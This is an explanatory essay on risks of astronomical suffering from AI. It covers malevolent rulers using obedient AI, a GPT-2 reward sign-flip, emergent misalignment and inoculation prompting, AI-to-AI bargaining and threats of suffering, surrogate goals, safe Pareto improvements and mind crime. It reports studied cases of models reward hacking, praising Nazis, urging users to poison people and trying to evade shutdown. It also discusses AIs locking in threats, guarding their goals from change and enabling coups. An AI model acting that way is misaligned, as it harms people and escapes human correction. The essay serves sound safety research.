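There is some evidence that people act on milder wishes of the same kind. Buhler notes that people take revenge in laboratory games, and states used to torture criminals to death in public. In a 2021 German survey, about 12% of people said they take revenge when seriously wronged. But endless torture is far more extreme than any of these cases, and someone who saw the victims might well relent.

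Althaus and colleagues reply that a ruler with a powerful AI might never have to see the victims. The AI could ask what should happen to the regime's enemies, the ruler could answer as casually as a survey participant, and the AI would carry out the answer. They compare this to the crew of the *Enola Gay*, who dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima but probably could not have killed its inhabitants by hand. This is a good reason not to dismiss the survey, but the 11–14% figure is still not a forecast. The results suggest that a vengeful ruler could find supporters in every country surveyed. They provide little evidence about how likely such a person is to gain that much power, or to use it this way after thinking about it.

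### An AI that obeys

An AI whose goals had nothing to do with people might kill everyone in pursuit of those goals, but it would have no reason to torture anyone as a punishment. An AI that faithfully carried out a vengeful ruler's wishes would keep the victims alive to punish them. So although alignment reduces the risk of extinction by AI, an aligned AI controlled by the wrong person could lead to something worse. This is a reason to care about who controls an aligned system, but only a weak argument against alignment itself, since most people who might use one are nothing like Stalin.

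One possible safeguard is to build an AI that does what its user would want after learning more and thinking longer. In Yudkowsky's proposed version, coherent extrapolated volition, the AI would also consider what people would want if they were more like the people they wished they were. Althaus and colleagues doubt that this would help with fanatics, who may wish to be more devout and less forgiving. They imagine a theocratic leader who obtains a superintelligent AI in 2040, after decades of ordering torture and executions. To correct his beliefs, the AI would have to convince him that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities. An AI that cared about his happiness might instead change the world to fit his beliefs.

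Yudkowsky once suggested that terrorists wise enough to build such an AI would probably have the humility to let it take everyone's values into account. But terrorists could steal the technology, and past fanatical regimes built rockets and nuclear weapons without gaining that humility. Another option is to give the AI fixed moral principles that no user can override. Althaus and colleagues think this is safer, as long as reasonable people choose the principles.

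A fanatical regime would not have to conquer the world to cause astronomical suffering. If several powers survive the arrival of advanced AI and can defend themselves easily, one of them could do as it liked within its own territory for a very long time. Althaus and colleagues think that controlling even 1% of the accessible universe would be enough.

### Proposed remedies

Althaus and Baumann would like to screen candidates for very powerful positions with tests that are hard to fake. The tests might use reports from former colleagues, or brain scans that show whether someone feels pleasure or distress when seeing others in pain. They compare this to a top-secret security clearance, for which investigators already interview former spouses and read psychiatric records. They would also screen the first people whose brains are uploaded, and anyone whose feedback shapes a very powerful AI.

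False positives are a serious problem because malevolent people are rare. Suppose 30 out of 1,000 candidates are dangerously malevolent, and a test better than any that exists catches 90% of them but also flags 10% of everyone else. It would flag 27 malevolent people and 97 others, so 78% of those flagged would be false positives. A positive result could justify a closer look at someone's past, but hardly a ban from office.

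Political abuse may be an even bigger problem. Althaus and Baumann warn that governments could falsely label opponents as psychopaths, and screening would matter most under the governments most likely to do this. Voters might also ignore the results, since some seem to like ruthless leaders. Genetic selection against dark traits carries similar dangers, because a regime could use it to breed out rebelliousness. Althaus and Baumann think it is too early to advocate publicly for such selection.

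Courts, elections and the separation of powers limit both cruel and mistaken leaders, without requiring anyone to diagnose them. Political stability also gives ruthless people fewer chances to gain power. Many people already work on these things, so it is hard to find improvements that others have missed. *Risks from malevolent actors*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, rates the whole area "Sometimes recommended" because 80,000 Hours knows of fewer high-impact opportunities there than in its top priorities.

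Althaus and colleagues now see more promise in measures aimed at AI. One is to prevent AI-enabled coups, in which a small group seizes power by using AI systems instead of soldiers and officials it would have to win over. Developers could train their systems to refuse to take part, and auditors could check the systems for secret loyalties to particular people. Compute governance, or controlling the advanced chips that AI needs, could keep the strongest systems away from fanatical regimes, provided nobody steals the finished models. However, export controls on chips can worsen relations between great powers and encourage the excluded country to build its own chips.

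Weakening sadists might not reduce s-risks overall. Buhler (2025), in *Sadism and s-risks from first principles*, points out that it could have side effects, such as making a large civilisation more likely to survive, with more agents who might come into conflict. That objection applies to almost anything that improves humanity's prospects, so it is a weak reason to leave sadists in power.

Critics who blame atrocities on imbalances of power think this approach targets the wrong people. A cure for fanaticism would probably not have stopped Genghis Khan, who tolerated many religions. Althaus and colleagues answer that a pure conqueror has no reason to make anyone suffer forever and would be open to a deal. That seems right for s-risks from deliberate punishment, but a conqueror might still work digital minds mercilessly or threaten rivals with torture, and an heir might have worse values.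 The critics therefore want to spread power widely so that people can resist any ruler, whatever the ruler believes.

Spreading power would make a worldwide tyranny less likely, but it could leave a small fanatical state free to torture people within its own borders. Althaus and colleagues suggest a universal law against deliberately inflicting extreme, involuntary suffering on any sentient being. Enforcing it against a well-defended state would require a powerful enforcer, and the critics would want to know who could stop that enforcer.

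## AI systems that become malicious through training errors

A mistake in training might turn an AI against people without anyone intending it. OpenAI had a small accident of this kind in 2019 with a version of GPT-2, an early language model.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, describe what happened. They wanted GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a positive tone. Labellers looked at four continuations at a time and picked the best, and the team used their choices to train a reward model, which predicts how people will rate a text. GPT-2 then wrote practice continuations, and the training adjusted it to raise this score:

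R = r − β log(π/ρ)

r is the predicted rating, and π and ρ are the probabilities that the new and original GPT-2 assign to the text. The second term penalises the model for drifting from ordinary English, and β sets the size of the penalty.

A change to the code then reversed the sign of the reward r, so the model scored higher for text that people would rate lower. This would usually produce gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the model learned to produce negative sentiment in natural English. The instructions told labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so GPT-2 soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening passage. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only when it had finished. They later suggested giving every labeller a way to stop a run, like the cord that halts a Toyota assembly line.

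The accident did no lasting harm, but it could only happen because the system contained a good model of what people like, which the error reversed.

### Near misses

Brian Tomasik, who writes the website Reducing Suffering, argues that the same could be true of a very powerful AI. An AI that only wants paperclips has no particular interest in creatures that can suffer. An AI with almost the right values might fill the universe with them. Tomasik calls this a near miss, meaning an attempt at alignment that falls just short and does enormous damage as a result. (In accident reports, a near miss is an incident that does no damage.)

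Tomasik's extreme example is an AI with a perfect representation of human values, V, and an error that makes it maximise −V. It would create whatever people consider worst, on the largest scale it could. In a milder example, people ask an AI to create as many happy minds as possible, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it creates vast numbers of minds with severe depression or schizophrenia. He expects far less suffering per mind in this case, because the AI isn't trying to cause any.

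People make similar mistakes with written instructions. In 2016, a Hillary Clinton campaign staffer meant to tell a colleague that a hacker's email was "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate". The hackers got into the campaign chairman's account, which would not have happened if the typo had produced gibberish instead of reversing the meaning.

Tomasik also roughly calculates when it would be better not to give an AI a concern for suffering. Suppose the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. An AI that opposes suffering can then prevent at most that millionth, while one with reversed values would produce the maximum. If the probability of a reversal exceeds about one in a million, the concern for suffering does more harm than good in expectation. He calls the calculation simplistic, and the millionth is only an illustration. Reversing ordinary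 human values would be about as bad anyway, since they already include a horror of torture.

The argument implies that more alignment research could raise or lower the risk of a near miss. The risk is roughly zero with no research, because nobody is aiming at human values, and zero with perfect research. It peaks somewhere in between, so the effect of more research depends on which side of the peak humanity is on. This covers only near misses, and Tomasik is unsure whether they are worse overall than other outcomes. An AI with roughly human values might at least avoid the worst agonies, while an indifferent one would have no reason not to simulate creatures in unbearable pain if the results were useful.

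A complete reversal is probably the least likely of these errors. Developers can check for sign errors, and a model that gave the worst possible answer to every question would fail early in testing. The 2019 team found their mistake as soon as they looked. A subtler error could go unnoticed for much longer, but it would usually do less harm.

### Keeping away from the worst designs

Yudkowsky proposes keeping an AI's design far from any that would produce a fate worse than death. An AI that explicitly represents human values as a function V breaks this rule, because flipping one sign would make it minimise V.

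One possible fix is to add a decoy to the AI's goal. The designers could give it the goal U = V + W, where V is the intended goal and W makes some harmless event, such as a particular string of characters appearing on a piece of paper, count as the worst possible outcome. If an error flipped the sign of U, the AI would fill the universe with these pieces of paper. Yudkowsky thinks this would fail because the event would only ever happen because of W, so the AI would leave W out of any successor it built. Choosing an event that would sometimes happen anyway might avoid this problem, provided W had too little weight to distract the AI from V.

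He prefers an AI that does limited tasks, avoids side effects its operators have not approved, and never contains a full description of human values. People who label examples for it could give death and everything worse the same "bad" label, so that it never learns to tell them apart. The same approach would not work for extinction, because any AI powerful enough to save the world is close in design to one that could destroy it. Far fewer designs would lead to fates worse than death, so designers can stay well away from them. DiGiovanni's guide also counts research into AI designs that reduce near-miss risks among the most robust ways to work on s-risks.

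This advice is hard to follow with language models. They learn from enormous amounts of human writing, including many depictions of villains, torturers and hell, so they learn what people dread before anyone trains them to be helpful.

### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025, researchers reported that surprisingly little extra training could make a language model act maliciously. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment and later work on it. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, giving the finished model extra training on 6,000 coding tasks in which each answer contained a security hole and no warning about it. The model learned to write insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also wrote that AIs should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and gave dangerous advice in response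 to harmless questions.

Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment. They measured it with eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and used another copy of GPT-4o to judge the answers. About 20% of the answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

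Three control experiments narrowed down the cause. Models trained on secure code behaved normally. So did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Models trained to obey harmful requests obeyed them but did not become broadly hostile, whereas the insecure-code models generally still refused such requests. Betley and colleagues conclude that the apparent intent behind the answers matters more than their content. A malicious assistant would secretly add security holes to a user's program, and the model seems to have learned to be that kind of assistant.

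Even the worst-affected models gave many normal answers, and the share of misaligned answers depended on trivial details of format. Asking for answers as Python strings, which resemble the training data, made misaligned answers more common and produced them even in models that had seemed unaffected.

The training data need not look dangerous. The Center on Long-Term Risk contributed to two follow-ups in 2025. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Mia Taylor and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on over a thousand examples of cheating on small tasks, such as writing a poem to exploit a flawed marking scheme. The model then produced fantasies about becoming a dictator, encouraged users to poison their husbands and tried to evade shutdown. The other study trained GPT-4.1 only on statements of unpopular taste, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and 15.9% of its answers to the usual questions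 were misaligned. Popular tastes had no such effect. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an even less visible route. A misaligned model writes lists of numbers, and a second model trained on them becomes misaligned, even after researchers remove numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

### Why malice matters more than other faults

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* explains these results in terms of personas, or bundles of traits that tend to occur together in human writing. Training a model to show one trait also strengthens the others in the bundle. Liking ugly music may go with being a contrarian or an outcast, and in fiction such characters are often up to no good. (That is a guess about the mechanism.)

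The Center focuses on spite, sadism and punitiveness because they give an agent a reason to cause suffering for its own sake. It used to study them mainly as causes of conflict between AI systems, but now also considers AIs that would want to cause suffering even without a conflict. The Center would rather a misaligned AI be indifferent to people than malicious, because an indifferent AI might harm people in pursuit of other goals but wouldn't seek their suffering for its own sake.

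Few of the published experiments measure these traits directly. A model that writes about enslaving humanity is hostile, but wanting power over people is different from wanting them to suffer. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* mentions unpublished work on whether training models on zero-sum games makes them spiteful, but gives no results.

### Inoculation prompting

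*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) proposes a low-effort way to stop a bad trait from spreading. Its example is training data in which every answer is in Spanish and in capital letters, although the developer wants the model to learn only the capitals.

1. The developer adds an instruction to every training example that asks for the unwanted trait, such as "You always speak in Spanish."
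2. The model trains on the examples as usual.
3. The developer removes the instruction before using the model.

The resulting model answers in English and still often uses capitals. Tan and colleagues think this works because the instruction to speak Spanish already makes the Spanish in the training data predictable. Training changes a model most where it predicts the data poorly, so the model learns little about speaking Spanish.

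For emergent misalignment, the instruction added during training was "You are a malicious, evil assistant." It greatly reduced misaligned answers from models trained on insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular tastes. A similar-looking instruction that did not mention the bad behaviour had no such effect, which supports the explanation. The inoculated models still wrote insecure code, so the method reduced the broader misalignment but did not remove the original fault.

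*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic has already used inoculation prompting to train its own models. It also reports a serious side effect. An inoculated model can pass the usual tests but turn hostile when a prompt resembles the training instruction, even if the prompt is harmless or means the opposite. For example, GPT-4.1 inoculated with "You are a malicious, evil assistant" gave misaligned answers when told to be direct and honest.

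Other remedies, including mixing the bad data with good data, had similar gaps. The table gives four of the results. In the last row, the training data mixed ordinary examples with harmless facts that together matched Hitler's biography, and the instruction was to adopt an unexpected character.

| Training | Measure | Without a cue | With a cue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes | Misaligned answers about boredom on a trip | 0% | 8.7% (a fishing trip) |
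| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code | Misaligned answers | Under 0.4% | 22.3% (coding format) |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code for teaching | Misaligned answers | Near 0% | 7.1% (teaching materials) |
| GPT-4.1, Hitler facts with inoculation | Answers naming itself Hitler | At most 1% in 7 of 10 models | Near 100% (training instruction) |

The third row qualifies the original control experiment, in which asking for insecure code for a good reason seemed to prevent the problem entirely. Further training on 10,000 good examples worked better, with GPT-4o then giving misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time, even with the coding cue. Inoculation also left less misalignment when GPT-4.1 trained on wrong answers it had written itself, which is closer to how Anthropic uses the method. The exact training instruction then produced 11.6% misaligned answers, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's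 answers, and other cues produced none. Training on self-written answers did not help every model, however.

Several teams have tried to close the gap. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) replaces the instruction with a small add-on that already has the bad trait, which the developer attaches during training and removes afterwards. Far fewer unrelated prompts then bring the trait back, though versions that preserve more of the wanted behaviour lose some of this advantage. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reports that it helps to leave the instruction off examples known to be safe, even if they make up only 5% of the data, as long as the model sees them often enough. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) uses an invented word as the cue and adds it at an earlier stage of training, but every cue it tested raised misalignment, and negating the instruction often failed to help.

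Inoculation may also appear to work partly because the model ties everything it learned to the instruction being present. When researchers at the Center varied the wording of the instruction across examples, both the wanted and unwanted traits appeared more often in ordinary use.

### From hostile text to lasting goals

None of these models tried to cause large-scale suffering or had the means to. For emergent misalignment to lead to an s-risk, a hostile persona would have to survive the rest of training, act consistently over long periods and gain enormous power. Its goals would also have to include causing suffering, not just gaining control.

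The evidence for consistency is weak. Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as diffuse and not directed at any goal, and warn that their tests may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice. An AI that was hostile in one answer and helpful in the next would struggle to carry out a long plan.

*A Case for Model Persona Research* (Warncke, Riché and Tan, 2025) explains why the Center studies personas. One limitation they list is that very strong training could push every AI towards the same useful traits, whatever persona it started with. A powerful AI might also have a character unlike anything in human writing, in which case human villains would be a poor guide to it. They call the research a bet that the first powerful systems will resemble today's.

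Two findings count against dismissing the risk. Emergent misalignment was stronger in GPT-4.1 than in weaker models, so greater ability has not so far prevented it. Developers also might not notice that a model is malicious and retrain it, because some models in the work on conditional misalignment looked fine on the standard questions. If an AI became able to protect its goals from change while it still had such a flaw, the flaw could become permanent. That is a reason to study the problem now, while mistakes are still easy to fix, but the experiments give no basis for estimating how likely this is.

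### Would a weaker AI cause more suffering?

According to an argument from March 2026, among misaligned AIs able to defeat humanity, the less capable ones would cause more suffering. A very capable AI could kill everyone within days. A weaker one would have to fight a long war, and might then keep people alive as workers because it could not yet build machines to replace them. A weaker AI with some distorted interest in people would also have to satisfy that interest with real people. Humans similarly keep chickens partly because they can't yet make meat as cheaply without them. On this view, delaying a failure of alignment is worthwhile even if the failure is inevitable.

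However, a weak AI is also more likely to fail, and a failed rebellion could frighten governments into preventing the next one. The argument is also more about the fate of people alive at the time than about s-risks. Even if an AI kept all eight billion of them in misery, it would take centuries for their combined years of suffering to equal the combined years of all human lives so far, and by then the AI would probably have found something better than human labour. Most of the suffering in an s-risk would come later, from whatever minds the AI chose to create. If it wanted them to suffer, its initial weakness would make little difference, because it could keep improving after it won.

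## Threats and conflict between advanced AI systems

An AI that does not care about suffering could still cause it on purpose to put pressure on a rival that does care. Neither system would have to be malicious, and the two could end up in conflict even if both preferred a peaceful deal.

### Why agents fight when both prefer peace

Suppose two AI systems, North and South, want the same 100 units of some resource, such as computing power or star systems. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning, and the fighting destroys 60 units. The winner gets the other 40, so each side gets 20 on average. Both would do better with any split that gives each more than 20.

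*Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, explains why people go to war in situations like this. One cause is private information. If North secretly has a 90% chance of winning, it expects 36 units from a fight and will turn down an offer of 30 that South considers generous. North can't convince South by announcing its strength, because a weak system would make the same announcement.

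Another cause is that one side may be unable to commit to a deal. If North is growing stronger, South may prefer to fight now, because nothing would stop North from demanding more later. Conflict can also arise over something that can't be divided, such as a throne or a holy site, though a lottery might settle it. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) give the example of two parties who draw lots for a territory instead of fighting over it, with odds that match each side's chance of winning the war. This only works if both parties can commit to accepting the result.

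Advanced AIs might be better than people at making binding commitments. They could let each other inspect their code, or hand decisions to a successor that has to follow published instructions. But binding commitments can also cause conflicts, as DiGiovanni points out in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (April 2026). If verifying a commitment takes time, two AIs could each lock in a demand for 60% of a resource before either sees the other's commitment.

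The table shows what North and South would get if each locked in a demand for 60 or 40 units, with North's share first. If both demand 40, they divide the remaining 20 equally.

| | South demands 60 | South demands 40 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **North demands 60** | 20, 20 | 60, 40 |
| **North demands 40** | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

If both demand 60, they fight and expect 20 each. Either would have got 40 by giving way, and an even split would have given each 50.

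This can happen even if both systems reason well. If North thinks there is a probability p that South will demand 60, it expects 60 − 40p from demanding 60 and 50 − 10p from demanding 40. Demanding 60 is better whenever p is below one third. So if each system thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to demand 40, both demand 60.

Promising to back down if the demands clash may not help. If South can see that North will back down, South should demand a lot. North may therefore prefer to make its demand unconditional, and South can reason the same way. DiGiovanni suggests in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* that an AI might even shut off information about its rival's commitments to show that those commitments can't influence it. This is risky because the rival might do the same.

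DiGiovanni's model is meant to cover any dispute over resources, including legal settlements, the values of a jointly trained successor, and the rules for colonizing space. It includes only two agents at a time, so it leaves out reputation. A system that expected many more negotiations might avoid fights to keep its partners, or start one to appear tough.

### Threats of suffering

Fighting over resources wastes them but doesn't necessarily make many minds suffer. Threats are more dangerous, because the most effective threat targets whatever the other side cares about. A rival could threaten a paperclip-maximising AI only with fewer paperclips, but it could threaten a compassionate AI with the creation of minds in agony.

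Suppose North is compassionate and South is indifferent to suffering. South demands 60 units and threatens to use 5 units to run digital minds that suffer if North refuses. North considers this as bad as losing 200 units. If North also holds out for 60, it ends up with 20 − 200 = −180. Without the threat, holding out made sense for North as long as the chance that South had locked in its demand for 60 was below one third. With the threat, that chance must be below one in 23, or about 4%. South therefore has a reason to make the threat even though it gains nothing from the suffering.

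If the stakes were astronomical, the scale of the suffering could be too. If each unit were a star, 5 units would power 5 × 10^25 emulated human minds, by Bostrom's figures. Together, those minds would experience more years of life in one second than all the humans who have ever lived.

This risk can arise even if alignment succeeds, because better values would give a ruthless rival more to threaten. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, an AI that had learned human preferences in order to serve them could attract threats to violate those preferences, for example by killing people.

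Whether South would carry out the threat is another matter. Once North has refused, creating the suffering costs South 5 units and gains it nothing, so a system that made a fresh decision at that point would not bother. It might still do it to convince future opponents that it doesn't bluff, or because it had bound itself in advance, perhaps by building a successor that had no choice. (An AI that training had made spiteful would need no such reason.)

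Binding itself makes sense for South only if North is likely to give in. Suppose the alternative is an even split, worth 50 to South. South gets 60 if the threat works and 15 if it fails (20 from the fight minus 5 for the suffering). If c is the probability that North gives in, the threat is worthwhile when 60c + 15(1 − c) > 50, so c must be above about 78%. If South knows that North never gives in, it should not make the threat.

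North could exploit this by adopting a policy of giving in 75% of the time. South would then lose more from threats than it gained, and would do better to ask for half. But South may have locked in its threat earlier, when it expected North to give in more often, and then there is a one in four chance that the suffering happens. The two systems may also disagree about whether half is fair.

### Surrogate goals

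According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed another defence in 2016, while he was at the Center. Some threats will fail, and this defence is meant to make their failure harmless. Baumann published the idea in 2017 and named it "surrogate goals". The Center also discussed it in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, its 2020 research agenda on how to stop AI systems from failing to cooperate. The Center says the agenda still influences its priorities.

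A surrogate goal is an extra goal that draws threats away from what an agent really cares about. With the same numbers as before, it would work like this:

1. Before South makes any threat, North adopts an extra goal unrelated to its others. Baumann's example is preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. North treats the sphere as a loss of 200 units, the same as the suffering, and lets South verify the change.
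2. South chooses what to threaten. North is equally likely to give in either way, but making the sphere costs 4.9 units rather than 5, so South threatens to make the sphere.
3. North responds as it would have responded to the original threat. If it gives in, South gets its 60 units.
4. If North refuses and holds out for 60, they fight and South makes the sphere. No digital minds suffer.

The table compares the results when the threat fails.

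| | South creates suffering | South makes the sphere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| South's payoff | 15 | 15.1 |
| North's payoff by its original goals | −180 | 20 |
| North's payoff including the extra goal | −180 | −180 |

The method works only if the bottom row stays the same. If North secretly thought the sphere was harmless, it would have no reason to give in, and if South found out, it would go back to threatening suffering. For the same reason, surrogate goals don't stop extortion, and North still loses units whenever it gives in. DiGiovanni adds that North doesn't strictly need new preferences, as long as it gives in to threats about the sphere as often as it would to equally credible threats of suffering.

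Choosing a surrogate goal is difficult. It should concern something that almost never happens by itself, or North will waste effort on it. It should also not overlap with North's other goals, because a threat against both would still do real harm. South might also threaten the sphere and the suffering together to raise the stakes. Baumann therefore suggests making bigger spheres count as worse, so that South can raise the stakes by threatening to make a bigger sphere instead.

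Threatening the sphere also has to be about as attractive as threatening to cause suffering was. If it is much more attractive, North will face more extortion. If the change makes threats less profitable, South may punish North for making it by targeting North's original goals.

South may know more than North about what it would lose by carrying out each threat, as Baumann notes in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*. If South would really lose only 3 units by creating the suffering, it would lose more by making the sphere, so it will threaten suffering after all. North could choose an object that is easier to make, but that would improve South's bargaining position. In this example the effect is small, because even if South lost nothing by making the sphere, the success rate it needs would only fall from 78% to 75%. The effect would be larger if carrying out the threat accounted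 for more of South's total losses. Those losses can come from damage to South's reputation and the reactions of third parties, as *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) explains. That might help North, since other AIs seem more likely to retaliate against a system that tortures minds than against one that makes a platinum sphere.

A more serious problem is that South may not believe North has the new goal. Observers learn what an agent cares about partly by watching how it spends its resources, and North spends a lot on preventing suffering and nothing on preventing spheres. North could spend something on preventing spheres to convince South, but then the new goal would interfere with everything else North wants. Baumann hopes that designers will be able to make an AI's goals visible to others, or give it the surrogate goal from the start. If South still doesn't believe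 North, North is roughly as well off as it would have been without the surrogate goal.

Yudkowsky's objection to decoys applies here too, because North would have a reason to delete its surrogate goal or to protect it with a second one. Baumann replies that North could also value keeping its new goals unchanged, but admits that this may not be satisfactory.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement makes someone better off and nobody worse off. A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party better off, whatever their original strategies were. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) introduced the idea using games in which each player sends a representative to play for them. The players may tell their representatives to ignore some strategies and to value outcomes differently than the players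 do.

North and South could use this method to avoid their fight. They agree that if their demands clash, they will simulate the war and let the winner take all 100 units, so each side can expect 50 on average. But they tell their representatives to bargain as if a clash were still worth only 20 to each. The representatives therefore face the same table as before. They will make the same demands if they play equivalent games in equivalent ways, which is a standard assumption in proofs about SPIs. Three of the four outcomes stay the same, and the clash improves from 20 each to an average of 50 each. The two sides don't need to know how likely a clash is or agree on a fair split.

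The instruction to bargain as if a clash were costly is essential. If the representatives valued a clash at 50, demanding 60 would be best whatever the other side did. South could then demand 60 without risk, and a cautious North that still demanded 40 would get 40 when it might otherwise have got 50.

DiGiovanni mentions the historical precedents of single combat between champions and "counting coup", in which Native American warriors won honour by touching an enemy in battle. Simulated wars would be a poor substitute for real ones if the simulated soldiers could suffer.

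SPIs also don't require the parties to agree on what would happen without a deal. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026) explains that even parties that can enforce any agreement may not know whether a particular deal is better for both of them, because they disagree about how the dispute would go without it and have reasons to hide what they believe. An SPI improves on that outcome whichever party is right, but it still needs promises that both sides can trust. *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, by Sauerberg and Oesterheld, studies SPIs based on promises whose breach the other side can detect afterwards, which might suit systems that can't fully inspect each other beforehand.

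### Renegotiation and its limits

An SPI benefits everyone if everyone adopts it, but each party still has to want to. DiGiovanni and colleagues study this problem with players who each submit a computer program that can read the other player's program before acting. Each program has a default way of bargaining. If the two defaults would clash, a renegotiation program proposes an outcome that is better for both players and accepts that outcome if the other program proposes the same one. Otherwise, it sticks to its default.

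In an example from DiGiovanni's agenda, two AIs bargain over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share. The other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation, both can keep their demands but propose to fight for control without the device.

If the two proposals don't match, the original problem returns. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program specify a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an outcome from the overlap. Their main theorem is that, under certain assumptions, players lose nothing by using programs that guarantee each side at least the payoff from its worst efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. In the table, each side's worst efficient outcome gives it 40, so the fight that leaves both with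 20 would not happen.

A player can safely accept a fallback that leaves its rival no better off than if the rival had given in completely, because the rival then has no reason to bargain harder.

The guarantee is weaker if the systems can make bigger demands. If either could demand all 100 units, the worst efficient outcome for the other would be 0, and a fight that left both with 20 would be consistent with the theorem. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that players can end up with no more than the guaranteed minimum.

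However, the theorem rules out the disasters that matter most for s-risks. North could not end up with −180, because it could get 0 by giving South everything. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, two sides facing mutually assured destruction will avoid it if both would rather yield to any demand than be annihilated.

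This protection depends on South not wanting the suffering for its own sake. If South were sadistic, an outcome full of suffering minds could be efficient, because removing the suffering would make South worse off. North's guaranteed minimum could then be terrible.

The theorem also needs strong assumptions. The players choose their programs at the same time, can read each other's code exactly and know each other's payoffs. They must also be certain that a rival will not punish them for being willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni says in the agenda that unpublished work suggests the choices may not have to be simultaneous. But the published method offers its fallback too freely, so a rival would have little to lose by bargaining harder. DiGiovanni thinks the method needs reworking.

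### Why an AI might refuse

An AI that expects a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) to make any conflict less harmful may demand more than it otherwise would, just as a merchant who knows that the local robbers carry toy guns has good reason to tell the guards to fight. The AI's rival can foresee this and refuse to take part in the SPI.

DiGiovanni discusses two conditions that might reassure the rival. Under participation independence, an AI makes the same demand whether or not its rival joins the SPI. Under foreknowledge independence, it makes the demand it would have made if it had known in advance that the rival would not join. An AI that demands 60% whatever its rival does meets the first condition, but it fails the second if it chose 60% only because it expected the rival to join and would otherwise have demanded 50%. Researchers have not settled whether the second condition is necessary.

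A later 2026 post by the Center on Long-Term Risk adds that an AI might refuse an SPI to signal that it is aggressive. The parties may also want different SPIs. For example, if North has a 90% chance of winning a war, it will want a simulated war, while South will prefer to toss a coin. They then face a milder form of the original bargaining problem, and can still fight if they fail to agree on an SPI.

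The agenda is mainly about preventing AIs or their developers from accidentally ruling out SPIs. For instance, developers might sensibly guard against misalignment by forbidding an AI from changing its values without human approval. But if a war between AIs killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult a human.

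The order of commitments may matter too. If North adopts its surrogate goal first, it will already want to avoid the sphere when it decides how much to demand, so it will be as careful as before. If it fixes its demands first, knowing that any later threats will involve only a harmless sphere, it has little reason for restraint. Rivals might therefore find a surrogate goal unacceptable if the AI adopting it had hurried to lock in its demands beforehand.

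The Center plans to test whether current models recommend rash commitments of this kind, and *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how to build such tests. DiGiovanni's informal impression in April 2026 was that models were mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs, but models change quickly. According to the agenda, it is also unclear how much the behaviour of current models reveals about that of future ones.

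### Whether advanced AIs would need this help

One objection to working on safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) is that an AI able to threaten astronomical suffering should also be able to work out how to bargain. DiGiovanni agrees that advanced AIs would probably use SPIs without outside help. The case for working on them today rests on the chance that someone closes off the option before AIs can use it, and on how much suffering a single failure could cause.

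Greater ability does not automatically prevent conflict. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* distinguishes problems posed by nature, which agents with a shared aim can overcome with better technology, from bargaining problems, which other agents pose. When one agent gets better at bargaining, the other may be getting better too. Even two highly capable systems could start with different beliefs about how the other will behave, and each could have good reasons to commit itself before finding out. Conflict between advanced AIs is therefore possible, but none of these models can show how often it would happen.

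If one AI gained overwhelming power before any rival could resist it, it would also have nobody to bargain with. The outcome would then depend on that AI's values, and surrogate goals would matter only if it later met an equal, perhaps from another civilisation. But several AIs might compete for that position first, and each could lose everything if another won. An AI that expected to lose would therefore risk little by making an extreme threat.

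## Conscious beings inside simulations

An AI with no rivals would have nobody to threaten, but it might still create minds that suffer in order to learn something from them. Bostrom coined the term "mind crime" for harm that happens entirely inside an AI's own computations. According to *Superintelligence 12*, a post from an online reading group on his book *Superintelligence*, his main example is an AI that simulates people to study human psychology and then quickly destroys them. If the simulated people are conscious, the AI has experimented on and killed them without doing anything an outsider would notice.

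### Reasons to simulate a mind

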